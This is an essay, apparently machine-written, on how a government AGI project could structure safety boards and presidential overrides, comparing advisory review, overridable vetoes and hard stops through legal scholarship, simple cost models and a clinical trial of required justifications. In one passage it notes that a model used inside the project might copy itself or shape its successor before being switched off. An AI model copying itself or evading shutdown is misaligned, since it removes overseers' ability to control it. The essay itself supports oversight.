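# The value of safety vetoes that a president can override

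## What an overridable safety veto is and what is claimed for it

A national AGI project is a single programme, run or controlled by a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Private companies still build the leading systems, but the proposal to move the work under the state has reached Congress. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) cite a formal recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Ackerman (2026) argued publicly for state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* in October 2026.

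Private companies could still own the laboratories in such a project. In *IV. The Project*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects something like a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with ties to the Defense Department like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that officials could run the work day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, of control over the AI, and of the chain of command.

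Any overridable safety veto would need safety gates, points at which work may not continue until a named person or body has judged it safe. A board of experts could hold that power, but a president might want to overrule it. Aschenbrenner imagines a week in which the safety measurements on the next system look ambiguous and a three-month delay would give more confidence. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is racing ahead. The board's job is to judge the measurements, but the president also has to weigh the theft and may get it wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their own haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

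The law that sets up the project has to settle in advance whether anyone in the chain of command may lawfully set aside the board's refusal. A refusal that nobody may set aside is a hard stop, whereas one that holds unless a named superior sets it aside by a prescribed procedure is an overridable veto. The superior's decision to go ahead in a particular case is an override.

### A board with the last word

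Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design, which has no override. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to permit or forbid key steps. For each model, the board would vote before the main training run and again before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour. It would also vote before anyone inside the project uses the model, for example to speed up research, and whenever the model is due to receive access to more systems, data or computing power.

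At each checkpoint the technical team has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This follows the model of nuclear regulation, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set comparable thresholds for AI, and a model would pass only on a supermajority vote. A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk, reversible matters such as a new evaluation technique.

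The burden of proof probably matters more than the voting rule. If the team cannot make its safety case, the project cannot proceed, even if the reason is that nobody yet knows how to make one. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to happen, since the project may be able to train very advanced models before watertight safety cases for them are possible. Refusals would then be routine, and a president in a hurry would face one early.

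This design makes stopping much easier than starting. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact, but would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within the hour. The longer the halt lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. The president could order an immediate halt alone, but only the board, again by supermajority, could decide to resume. Lawyers dispute whether a statute can bind a president in this way. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that officers who exercise the president's power must be removable at will, but it did not settle the limits of that power.

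Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's remit to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to others, but concedes that no clear line separates the two. A president who wanted to go ahead might therefore declare the decision strategic and so outside the board's remit. This tactic, reclassification, avoids a safety gate without requiring an override.

### Who decides in the other designs

Other proposals leave more to the executive, mostly because they specify little. Aschenbrenner wants a single government chain of command, with Congress involved and Senate confirmation for key officials. He describes no safety board with a veto, and says that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would work. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt if there is evidence of a serious security breach, if the system looks too difficult to control, or if oversight is at risk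 of failing. They make the project's leaders answerable to elected representatives, on the model of civilian command over the military. They leave it to the designers to decide which decisions count as major and how many people must approve them. Under both proposals, the president would in practice make the final decision unless Congress legislated otherwise.

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project shared among nine founding democracies. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most things alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The note's examples are the choice of what to align the AI to, releases of model weights, and deployment. Training runs are not among them, so the United States might be able to start a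 dangerous one on its own vote. However, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Here too, more people could stop the work than could start it, though other governments, rather than a board, would check the American executive.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose the vetoes furthest from executive control. Committees on which affected communities have equal power with technical experts would hold binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research for military use. The proposal is designed for universities, funders and conferences, so it would need substantial changes to fit a state project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the matter as unresolved, and includes among its research questions how a US project could ensure that people follow its safety commitments.

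### From advice to a hard stop

The precedents that Hastings-Woodhouse draws from nuclear history differ in how much authority they carry. The Interim Committee of 1945 only advised the president on atomic energy, and the four physicists who advised the committee were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can oblige the Department of Energy to answer its recommendations but not to accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding policy for reactors.

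The overridable veto is missing from that list. Its best-known advocate is the law professor Katyal, who argued in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) for checks inside the executive branch that would restrain presidents from day to day but remain "subject to presidential override".

| Design | If the board objects and nobody acts | What going ahead takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Work continues | Nothing | Interim Committee |
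| Comply or explain | The project owes an answer | Stated reasons | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| Overridable veto | Work stays stopped | An override by a named superior | Katyal's internal checks |
| Hard stop | Work stays stopped | A new decision by the board | Hastings-Woodhouse's board |

Safety review that is only advisory is still being proposed for private AI companies. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that under the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the evaluator of a new model could not block its deployment.

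An overridable veto requires the people running a project to stop and persuade somebody above them to override it. Under a "comply or explain" rule, they can depart from the rule on their own authority as long as they state their reasons. The two can look much alike on paper because both may end in a signed page of reasons.

### What an override clause contains

The strength of an overridable veto depends on how its clause is drafted. The clause has to specify what triggers the veto, what happens if nobody acts, who may override it, what written form is required, how long the waiting period lasts, who is told, and when the override expires. A careless choice on any of these can make the veto merely advisory.

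The trigger for an override is hard to draft because a board with a supermajority rule can block a step without a majority against it. If a five-member board needed four votes to approve a step, three votes in favour would leave the work stopped. The clause has to say whether that counts as a refusal the president can override. The default when the board does nothing matters just as much. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's default, the project stays where it is. If objections instead lapsed after thirty days unless the board renewed them, the project could go ahead without the board's approval.

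If the president can delegate the override to the project's director, the person under most pressure to go faster can overrule the board. Harris and Harris note that in some contexts even base commanders have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, because response times are short. They expect an AI project to need some delegation too, and want its designers to separate the decisions that a few people can make in real time from those that must go to someone with more democratic accountability.

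A law that lets the president override the board must expressly require written reasons, or the president will not have to give any. Federal agencies must give public notice of their binding decisions, consider comments and explain the result, but presidents don't have to, even when they use a power that comes purely from a statute. Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, traces this gap to *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, where the Supreme Court read the Administrative Procedure Act, which imposes these duties, as covering agencies but not the president. The policy group ARI (2026) already complains that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier AI models on criteria it has not specified.

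A waiting period separates the president's signature on an override from the restart of the halted work. A one-hour wait would be little more than a formality, but a six-month wait would amount to a hard stop in a race where the lead is three months.

Limiting who is told conflicts with every other purpose of the clause. Harris and Harris want only a few people to have information about major decisions, to prevent leaks. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and advises against repeating that. One compromise would be to notify the board and a few members of Congress with security clearances.

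How much a single override covers depends on when it expires. Katyal refers to "temporary departures when the need is great", which suggests that each override covers one step. An override that also covers later training runs is a waiver, meaning advance permission not to meet a stated safety requirement.

### The case for a veto that a president can override

Katyal wrote about the war on terror, in which he thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president. He openly presents checks inside the executive branch as second-best to checks by Congress. He grants that presidents control the executive branch and that speed is often a virtue in a crisis. But officials make many counterterrorism decisions in secret, the decisions often affect people who cannot vote, and their long-term effects are easy to miss. A classified AGI project would probably share at least the secrecy and the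 long-term effects. An overridable veto has four claimed benefits, each with a somewhat different source.

The most modest benefit claimed for an overridable veto is a record of the president's reasons for going ahead. Given the gap that Kovacs describes, those reasons may otherwise never be written down. A clause that requires them in writing records what the president knew and believed before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can revise the reasoning afterwards. Katyal would add reports to Congress, so that someone outside the executive branch reads the record.

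Attribution goes further, since it ties the decision to the person who made it. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for it in the Federalist Papers, writing that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a line the Supreme Court quotes in *Slaughter*. Hamilton was arguing for a single president and would hardly have welcomed a board with a veto, but his reasoning suits an overridable veto rather well. A president who receives only advice can say that the experts were divided, and one facing a veto that can't be overridden can blame the board for the delay. Overriding a veto identifies the president as the person responsible for the decision.

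Extra time matters more in AI than in most fields if progress is as fast as the designers of these projects expect. Forethought argues that the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. A waiting period would give a shorter delay, in which staff could finish a test or analysts could check whether a rival's breakthrough was real. Katyal makes the related argument that the State and Defense Departments decide better when they have to convince each other.

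The boldest claim is that the political consequences of overriding a veto deter presidents from doing it. Katyal compares internal checks to the filibuster, the Senate device for delaying a vote, which does not tremendously constrain presidents either. He argues that modest checks can create "sufficient deterrent costs" when reporting requirements back them up. In its strongest form, the claim is that the veto has most of its effect without being overridden, because a president who would otherwise have allowed a doubtful step drops it to avoid signing a statement and facing an angry committee. Presidents then override the veto only in the cases that matter most to them, and a count of overrides misses the steps they dropped.

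### The objection from habituation

All of this assumes that overrides stay unusual. That assumption could fail through habituation, in which each override makes the next one easier and less noticed. None of the AGI-project designs above contains an override clause, so none addresses this problem, but other writers have made parts of the objection.

Katyal raises an objection to his own argument. He warns that the formal power of an override "will eclipse everything else", leaving officials afraid that the president will overrule or fire them. Board members who expect to be overruled may stop refusing approval. The record would then show a run of approvals and no overrides, which a perfect deterrent would also produce.

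Sahoo and colleagues dispute the value of the record itself. They call the problem "ethics laundering", in which a documented process of "due consideration" takes the place of a changed decision and everyone involved feels they have done their duty. In their appendix's toy model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce in a chain of n actors is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the rest. With the default values of α = 0.95 and six actors, that share is about 13 per cent, and voluntary restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every actor then documents everything, perceived responsibility scores 100 out of 100, while the harm prevented is the product of the other two figures, about 2 per cent. The model assumes that a binding veto raises enforceability to 100 per cent, so it illustrates the worry without testing it. It also has no setting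 for a veto that somebody can override.

Repeated overrides could also teach a president to distrust the board even when it is right. Suppose the board refuses ten steps, each of which it correctly judges to carry a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. If the president overrides all ten refusals, there is still roughly a 60 per cent chance that no harm follows. The president would then have ten apparent proofs that the board is too nervous. Staff would copy the reasons from the previous form, and the committee in Congress would stop reading the notices. If Hastings-Woodhouse is right that safety cases will often be impossible to make, a board that required them could quickly reach ten refusals. Taken this far, the objection implies that an overridable veto is worse than plain advice, because the signed form makes a dangerous step look as if it had passed a check.

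## What theory predicts about costly overrides

Whether an overridable veto is better or worse than plain advice depends largely on what an override costs the president. Suppose the board refuses a step, and the president expects a benefit B from going ahead anyway, after allowing for the risk the president thinks it carries. An override has a political cost C, such as a hostile hearing in Congress, and a delay cost D from what the project loses during the waiting period. The president overrides if B is greater than C + D and otherwise accepts the refusal.

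Suppose B is spread evenly from 0 to 100, in arbitrary units, across the board's vetoes, and C + D is 20. Vetoes of steps worth less than 20 then hold, which is one veto in five. Advice that the president could ignore without penalty would stop none of these steps.

The veto stops the steps the president wanted least. They are worth 10 each on average, against 60 for the steps that go ahead, so stopping a fifth of the steps takes away only 4 per cent of the benefit the president hoped for. The veto prevents about a fifth of the expected harm if a step's danger is unrelated to its value, but only about 4 per cent if danger rises in proportion to value. The second case seems likelier when the most capable models are both the most useful and the hardest to control.

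A refusal can also change the president's estimate of the risk, which makes the veto stronger than the override cost alone would. Suppose a step gains 60 if it goes well and loses 200 if it fails. The president puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent, which makes the step worth 47 (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 200). The board then persuades the president that the chance is 20 per cent, and the value drops to 8. If the board could only advise, the president would still go ahead, since 8 is positive. A president who faced an override cost of 20 but ignored the board's reasons would also go ahead, since 47 exceeds 20. The refusal holds only if the president both believes the board and faces the cost, because the step is then worth −12.

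### When each override makes the next one cheaper

Habituation lowers the cost of overriding. If C + D falls by a fifth after each override, the share of refusals that hold drops from 20 per cent to 16 after the first, about 10 after the third and about 2 after the tenth. The one-fifth rate is invented for this example. Trials of required justifications and NASA's launch records come closer to measuring a real one.

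The cumulative effect is larger than it appears from those percentages. If the cost stayed constant, the veto would hold about 20 times in 100 refusals. If the cost fell by a fifth with each override, the veto would hold about 1.1 times in total, no matter how many refusals the board issued. The president would typically reach the tenth override by the eleventh refusal.

Part of the cost of an override may persist with repeated use. Journalists lose interest by the fifth signed statement, but a thirty-day waiting period is just as long the fifth time. If the costs of embarrassment (C) and delay (D) both start at 10 and only C shrinks, the share of refusals that hold never falls below 10 per cent. Staff could also reduce D, for instance by asking for the override early and doing other work while they wait. Still, the cost of a fixed delay should wear off less than the cost of embarrassment.

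### Races and wars

The veto fails when the president sees the most to gain from going ahead. Suppose a war or news of a rival's progress adds 50 to the value the president sees in every step, so that B now runs from 50 to 150. Every step is then worth more than 20, so the president overrides every refusal.

A race also increases the loss from delay, but this does not necessarily restore the veto, because delay takes away only part of what the president stands to gain. If waiting destroys a tenth of B and the political cost is 10, the president overrides whenever B is above about 11. To stop a step worth 150, the wait would have to destroy more than nine-tenths of its value, and a wait that long is effectively a hard stop.

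Katyal would probably accept this result, since he wanted presidents to be able to depart from the checks when the need is great. But B measures what the president believes, so a false report that China is a month from success raises it as much as a true one. The president would therefore override the veto as readily for a mistaken alarm as for a real emergency.

### A hard stop that somebody can evade

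A president can still evade a hard stop or have it abolished. The president might declare the step outside the board's remit, or ask Congress to repeal the law. Let q be the chance that the president succeeds in doing either at each refusal. If the president only ever evades the hard stop, it survives each time and holds in a share 1 − q of cases. If Congress repeals it, it no longer applies to any later refusal.

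| Chance q at each refusal | Refusals in ten that hold if q is one-off evasion | Refusals in ten that hold if q is abolition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The overridable veto holds in two cases out of ten if the cost of overriding it stays at 20, and in about one if habituation erodes that cost. Over ten refusals, a hard stop that risks abolition therefore does better than the constant-cost veto if q is below about a third, and better than the eroding one if q is below about a half. The constant-cost veto eventually catches up, but with q at 0.1 it needs 45 refusals to hold as often as the hard stop, which holds nine times on average before it is abolished.

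These figures treat q as fixed, but it would not be, because a president will repeal the law when B is high enough to justify the cost of repeal. If that cost is 80, a fifth of refusals fail, and the hard stop is in effect a veto that costs 80 to override instead of 20.

This is also the best argument for including an override. A board that blocks a step worth 90 gives the president a reason to abolish it, and once abolished it can't stop minor steps either. An easier, lawful way around the veto might let the board survive the crisis. That depends on how much the override reduces q, which the model does not determine.

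### Where the political cost comes from

The political cost C is the hardest part of the model to estimate. One account of it comes from Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which treats an international crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At any point, either leader can attack, give way or raise the stakes. Giving way brings "audience costs", a political penalty at home that grows the longer the public quarrel lasts. Because bluffing risks this penalty, each side can learn from the other's persistence whether the other would rather fight than settle.

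Audience costs could strengthen a safety veto if the president has publicly promised to respect the board, or weaken it if the president has promised to beat China and would be criticized for accepting a refusal. In the second case, the audience cost of accepting the refusal grows the longer the dispute stays in the news. If that cost is 15, the president overrides whenever B is above 5, and only one refusal in twenty stands.

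It is also uncertain how often voters punish leaders for being inconsistent. Clear cases are rare in the crises since 1945, partly because voters care more about whether a policy is right than whether a leader has been consistent. A classified project would have hardly any audience, although a small one might be enough if its members could punish the president together. A few committee chairs who controlled the project's budget could probably do that.

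*Complementary Constraints* (Nzelibe and Stephenson, 2010) models something closer to an overridable veto. It compares a president who must get Congress's approval for a war with one who may ask for approval but can go to war without it, even if Congress objects. In the paper's worked example, a voter gets 1 from a successful war, 0 from a failed one and 0.5 from staying out, so she wants war only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. There is a one-in-four chance that a pro-war interest group has captured the president, who then gets an extra 0.4 from any war. Re-election is worth 1 to the president. The voter doesn't know the chance of success or whether the president has been captured, but she sees who objected and how the war turned out.

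The voter's best strategy is to re-elect the president 90 per cent of the time if the president backs down after Congress objects. If the president goes ahead anyway, the voter always re-elects after a success and never after a failure. Compared with backing down, an override can therefore raise the president's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points or lower it by 90.

Let p be the chance of success. An unbiased president who goes ahead expects p from the war and p from the election, or 2p in total. Backing down is worth 1.4 (0.5 for staying out and 0.9 for the likely re-election), so an unbiased president overrides only if p is above 70 per cent. A biased president expects 2p + 0.4 and overrides if p is above 50 per cent, which is also the voter's threshold. If Congress approves the war instead, the president stands to gain or lose 50 points, so approval works as political insurance.

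With these inputs, the optional check gives the voter the highest expected payoff, 0.62388, compared with 0.62385 under a mandatory check and 0.62125 under a president with sole authority. The margin over the mandatory check is tiny, and Nzelibe and Stephenson caution that its size means little because they chose the inputs arbitrarily. They put more weight on the ranking, which they prove for the general case in the formal companion paper, Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*.

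The result supports an overridable veto, but it depends on voters knowing that somebody objected, which they would not in a secret project. It also depends on the president having an election to lose. With the same numbers, a biased president who cannot run again would go to war whenever the chance of success was above 10 per cent.

Rare disasters create a deeper problem, because voters can do no worse to a president than remove them from office. In the earlier example, the board correctly sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster in each step it refuses. A president who fully accepted that estimate would have a 95 per cent chance of re-election after an override, against 90 per cent after backing down, so overriding would improve their chances. Even if voters always re-elected presidents who backed down, an override would lower the chance of re-election by only five percentage points. The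 theory therefore predicts that electoral punishment will restrain gambles that often fail, such as wars, much better than gambles that seldom fail but do enormous damage.

The historical evidence is limited. Nzelibe and Stephenson point out that Bill Clinton's approval ratings did not move after the 1999 air war over Kosovo, which Congress never formally approved and the press largely judged a success. Harry Truman also fought in Korea without authorisation, and his ratings fell to the twenties when the war went badly. This fits the lopsided strategy, but they admit that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that sharing a decision makes it harder for voters to see who is to blame.

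Their model also predicts posturing. A president who privately does not want a war can propose it anyway, let Congress object, and then earn credit for respecting the objection. In the model, this raises the chance of re-election from 50 to 90 per cent. A president could do the same with a safety board by submitting steps that the project never meant to take. Some of the board's refusals would then appear to hold without having prevented anything.

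### When a delay is worth having

Posner and Gersen (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that restrictions on when officials may make laws and regulations can reduce conflicts of interest between officials and the public, and can correct flaws in collective decision-making, which they call "deliberative pathologies". They add that timing determines who benefits and who bears the burdens. For instance, a waiting period that ran past an election would pass the credit and blame for an override to the next president.

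Waiting is not always worthwhile. Fagan and Khan, in a working paper on the timing of legal rules, summarise an earlier model in which lawmakers gain from delay when they cannot recover what they spend on making a rule and when the legal environment is becoming more certain. Delay is also more attractive if the rule will be worth more later and would bring little immediate benefit. A large training run meets the first condition, since the computing time cannot be recovered. In a race with China, the last condition fails because going ahead now would bring more than a little immediate benefit.

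Waiting before overriding a safety veto has value only if new information or new objectors can arrive before the wait ends. For example, the step that the president values at 8 has a 20 per cent chance of failure. If a test could show for certain whether the step would fail, the president would go ahead only if it was safe, and the expected value would rise to 48 (0.8 × 60). Before subtracting any loss from the delay, waiting is therefore worth 40 if the test is sure to finish in time, 20 if there is an even chance that it will, and nothing if the test takes six weeks and the waiting period is four.

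New objectors need a means of acting against the override and enough notice to use it. A committee that can withhold money has such a means, and an allied government that supplies chips might too. An official who receives the notice on the morning the run restarts can do very little. If the clause doesn't require notifying anyone new, the main benefit left is that the president might calm down during the wait.

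### How presidents and safety staff adapt

The model so far gives the president two options, but a third is to reclassify a step as outside the safety gate. Officials have already reclassified cases under existing AI rules. If reclassifying costs 5 and overriding costs 20, the president will reclassify, and only one refusal in twenty will hold. Making overrides harder would then achieve nothing, because how often the gate holds depends on the least costly way past it. This weakness is worse for a hard stop, which a president can get past only by evading or abolishing it. One remedy is to let the board decide which steps fall under the gate.

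Safety staff would adapt too. A board member might see a 10 per cent chance of a harm that she values at 100. If she objects, she loses some standing with colleagues, a loss she values at 1. When one refusal in five holds, her objection prevents an expected harm of 2, so she objects. If the cost of an override falls by a fifth each time, the share of refusals that hold falls with it, to about 8 per cent after four overrides. The expected benefit of objecting is then about 0.8, so she stops objecting, although her view of the danger has not changed.

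Self-protection pushes staff in the opposite direction. If a board member approves a step that then fails, she shares the blame, but if she objected and the president overruled her, the signed record clears her. Suppose she counts that blame as a loss of 50. A 5 per cent chance of failure then gives an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the 1 she loses by objecting, so she objects even if she thinks the step is worth the risk. The president's power to override makes objecting easier still, because she can tell herself that the president will go ahead if the step matters enough. Under a hard stop, she would also have to answer for the delay.

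Attribution therefore has a drawback that its advocates tend to overlook. A record that protects everyone who objected encourages doubtful objections. More objections lead to more overrides, and under habituation each override makes the next one easier. A board could refuse too much at first, then stop objecting once its refusals no longer mattered. The model does not show which tendency would dominate. Recording the reasons for both approvals and refusals would be a partial remedy, because a careless objection would then also carry some risk for the person who made it.

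### Blame after a harm that nobody can undo

Attribution lets people know whom to blame, but blame cannot repair an irreversible harm. To prevent such harm, the prospect of blame must deter the president beforehand.

Deterrence is very hard when failure is unlikely. Suppose a president gains 60 from a step that has a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The prospect of blame would deter this president only if being blamed meant losing at least 1,200, since one-twentieth of 1,200 is 60. Losing office and reputation might amount to a loss of 100. The harm could also come to light after the president had left office. A bad enough disaster might leave nobody able to hold a hearing, or to learn from it and tighten the rules as people can after an ordinary accident.

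Presidents would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and a defender of the override could cite this in its favor. B already reflects this harm to the extent that the president believes in the danger. The dispute is then about whether the president believes the board, and later blame does little to settle that.

A written record can be useful before any harm occurs. If the president's written reasons rest on an intelligence report that a committee member knows is wrong, she can say so during the waiting period. Small failures might also help, since a visible accident after the second override could push the political cost of overriding back up before the project reached an irreversible step. But this requires the small failures to come before that step, and a run of overrides without accidents would lower the cost instead.

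The objection is therefore weakest for steps that the project can undo. Hastings-Woodhouse already lets the board settle reversible, lower-risk matters by simple majority, and a statute could use the same distinction to decide which refusals a president may override. Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible. Letting staff use a model inside the project is harder to classify, because they can switch it off, but by then it may have copied itself or shaped its successor. Somebody would have to decide which steps count as reversible, and a president in a hurry would want to make that decision.

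### Breaking the rule openly

Legal scholars have argued over a similar choice about emergency powers: whether to write exceptions into the law, or keep it absolute and accept that officials will sometimes break it. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, defends keeping it absolute. He imagines that the police hold a suspect who has certainly planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and are sure that only torture will reveal where it is. He expects them to use torture whatever the law says. Afterwards they would probably deny it, or reclassify it by claiming that their methods fell short of torture.

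Gross would keep the ban on torture and have officials who break it say so openly. The public may then prosecute or impeach them, or its representatives may pass an act of indemnity, a law that lifts their liability. For an AGI project, this would mean a hard stop with no override clause. A president who believed that the country's survival required the next training run would have to break the law to order it, admit it openly, and ask Congress for forgiveness.

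His main reason is that lawful exceptions spread. In Israel, officials used emergency orders to send strikers back to work without special urgency, and the ease of doing so had a "narcotic effect" on them. In Ireland, the police stretched antiterrorism laws to cover ordinary crime, and the legislature later wrote the same powers into the ordinary criminal law. Both cases look much like habituation.

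Officials who break the law, by contrast, are meant to keep facing a risk of punishment. They have to admit to the illegal act and give reasons for it, without knowing whether the public will forgive them. Gross writes in a summary of his argument that this uncertainty "raises the cost of taking an extralegal course of action", though he thinks officials would still act when the stakes were high enough. He also quotes the maxim that "an act legally done can always be drawn into precedent", whereas an open breach leaves the rule standing. In the model, if the penalty is worth 100 and there is an even chance of forgiveness, the expected penalty is 50 and half of all refusals hold.

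Dyzenhaus replies in *Constitution of Law* that officials will come to expect, correctly, an act of indemnity. If the chance of forgiveness rises from 50 per cent to 80 and then 95, the expected penalty falls from 50 per cent of the full penalty to 20 and then 5. Emergency action would again become habitual, through politics instead of law, and Gross concedes that emergency actions may set political precedents.

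The legal part of the penalty for an American president is smaller than when Gross wrote, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Gross also acknowledges the objection that his scheme doesn't stop officials from abandoning the duty of candour along with the other rules, and a classified project would make that easy.

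### Writing the exception into the law

The case for written exceptions is much older. *The Ethics of Emergency* begins with Machiavelli's warning that if a republic gets used to breaking its laws for good purposes, people will soon break them for bad ones. He concluded that the law should contain a remedy for every emergency. Gross doubts that general rules can anticipate exceptional events. Yet people whose job is to prepare for emergencies rely on rules, as *In Case of Emergency* (2009) points out. Airlines tell passengers in advance to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children.

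Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes such a scheme for terrorist attacks, which he thought more likely to cause short-term panic than to threaten the state's existence. The legislature would have to endorse a state of emergency soon after the executive declared it, then renew it at short intervals by ever larger majorities. Repeated use would become harder, the reverse of habituation. Suppose an override clause worked the same way, with the cost starting at 20 and rising by a quarter after each override instead of falling by a fifth. About 43% of refusals would hold, compared with 10% when the cost falls. After eight overrides the cost would pass 100, making the veto a hard stop.

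Dyzenhaus doubts that a president who claimed necessity would respect such a scheme. Bruce Ackerman relies on the courts to denounce a president who ignored it, yet he gives them a small role during the emergency because they have so often given way. Dyzenhaus finds the same weakness in an older proposal by the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, who held that the person who declares an emergency should never gain the extra powers. Rossiter's leading example, Abraham Lincoln, declared the emergency and gained the powers himself. An override clause that lets the president decide when it applies would also break Rossiter's rule.

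Dyzenhaus's other argument applies more directly to signed overrides. He distinguishes a legal black hole, where no law constrains the government, from a grey hole, where some legal constraints exist but are too weak to stop it from doing as it pleases. He considers grey holes worse because the procedure hides how little the law constrains the government, and he writes that a little legality can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none".

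Dyzenhaus's example is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a Supreme Court case on the detention of so-called enemy combatants. According to the leading opinion, Congress had authorised the detention in general terms, and a military tribunal could hear the detainees' challenges. Dyzenhaus thinks this gave them no real chance to contest their cases. He prefers Justice Thomas's view that the president could detain them without any authorisation from Congress, because it at least makes plain that the rule of law is not operating.

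A weak override clause could be a grey hole of this kind. Suppose that ignoring the board's non-binding advice would do a president 25 units of political damage, because the press would report that the president had brushed the experts aside. If overriding a veto through a lawful procedure would do only 20, because the president could say that everyone followed the procedure, then the objection that an overridable veto is worse than advice would be correct, since the veto would make it easier to go ahead. The objection fails if the procedure adds more political damage than its appearance of legality removes.

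*Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) argues that American administrative law inevitably contains both black and grey holes, and that trying to remove them is utopian. The title refers to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that no legal norm can bind the sovereign in an emergency. If the paper is right, a signed override should be compared with what a president would do without an override clause, and a small cost may be the most that the law can impose.

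Dyzenhaus rejects that conclusion, but he does not want officials to act outside the law either. He proposes a statute that lets judges check whether the government's response to an emergency respects basic legal principles. A similar statute for safety vetoes would let a court, or a committee with access to the secret evidence, reject an override if the president's reasons were inadequate. A president with good reasons could still override the veto.

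## Trials of required justifications and hard stops

Hospitals have run experiments on doctors that are comparable to randomly assigning presidents to different safety boards, which no one can do. When a doctor orders a drug or a test, the ordering software can show a warning, request a written reason or block the order. Researchers have randomly assigned doctors to these designs and counted the orders that went ahead. The results measure how many decisions a modest obstacle stops and whether it becomes less effective with use, both of which had to be invented for the cost model.

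### A written reason in the patient's record

Doctors widely prescribe antibiotics for acute respiratory infections, even though viruses cause most of them. In a 2016 trial, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways of reducing these prescriptions among 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received training in the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months.

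The intervention closest to a signed override was "accountable justification". Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) describe its pilot for the trial in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software summarised the guideline and asked for a written reason. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that the clinician had given no justification. The clinician could always go ahead with the prescription, and cancelling it removed the request.

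A second intervention, "suggested alternatives", listed other treatments but did not ask clinicians for a reason. The third, "peer comparison", sent clinicians a monthly email comparing their prescribing rate with that of the lowest prescribers.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Estimated extra fall, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
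| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in the practices where clinicians were prompted for a reason, but it also fell by 11.0 percentage points in the control practices. If the justification group had fallen by only 11.0 points, it would have finished at 12.2 per cent, so the estimated effect of the prompt is the remaining 7.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). By that estimate, the prompt prevented a little over half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would otherwise have remained. The statistical model also adjusts for earlier trends and for practices that had several interventions, so its estimates need not match simple subtraction.

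The trial is only weak evidence that the prompt worked because it required a reason. The menu of alternatives had no significant effect, but the two estimates are only two points apart, and the interval for the menu, from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 0.1, covers most of the interval for the prompt. Some of the prompt's effect could also have come from the interruption or the reminder of the guideline.

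The prompt's effect showed no sign of fading over the 18 months, which is evidence against rapid habituation. But clinicians did not see the prompt often. The trial included 16,959 relevant visits during the intervention, about 68 per clinician or fewer than four a month, and the prompt appeared only at visits where the clinician tried to prescribe.

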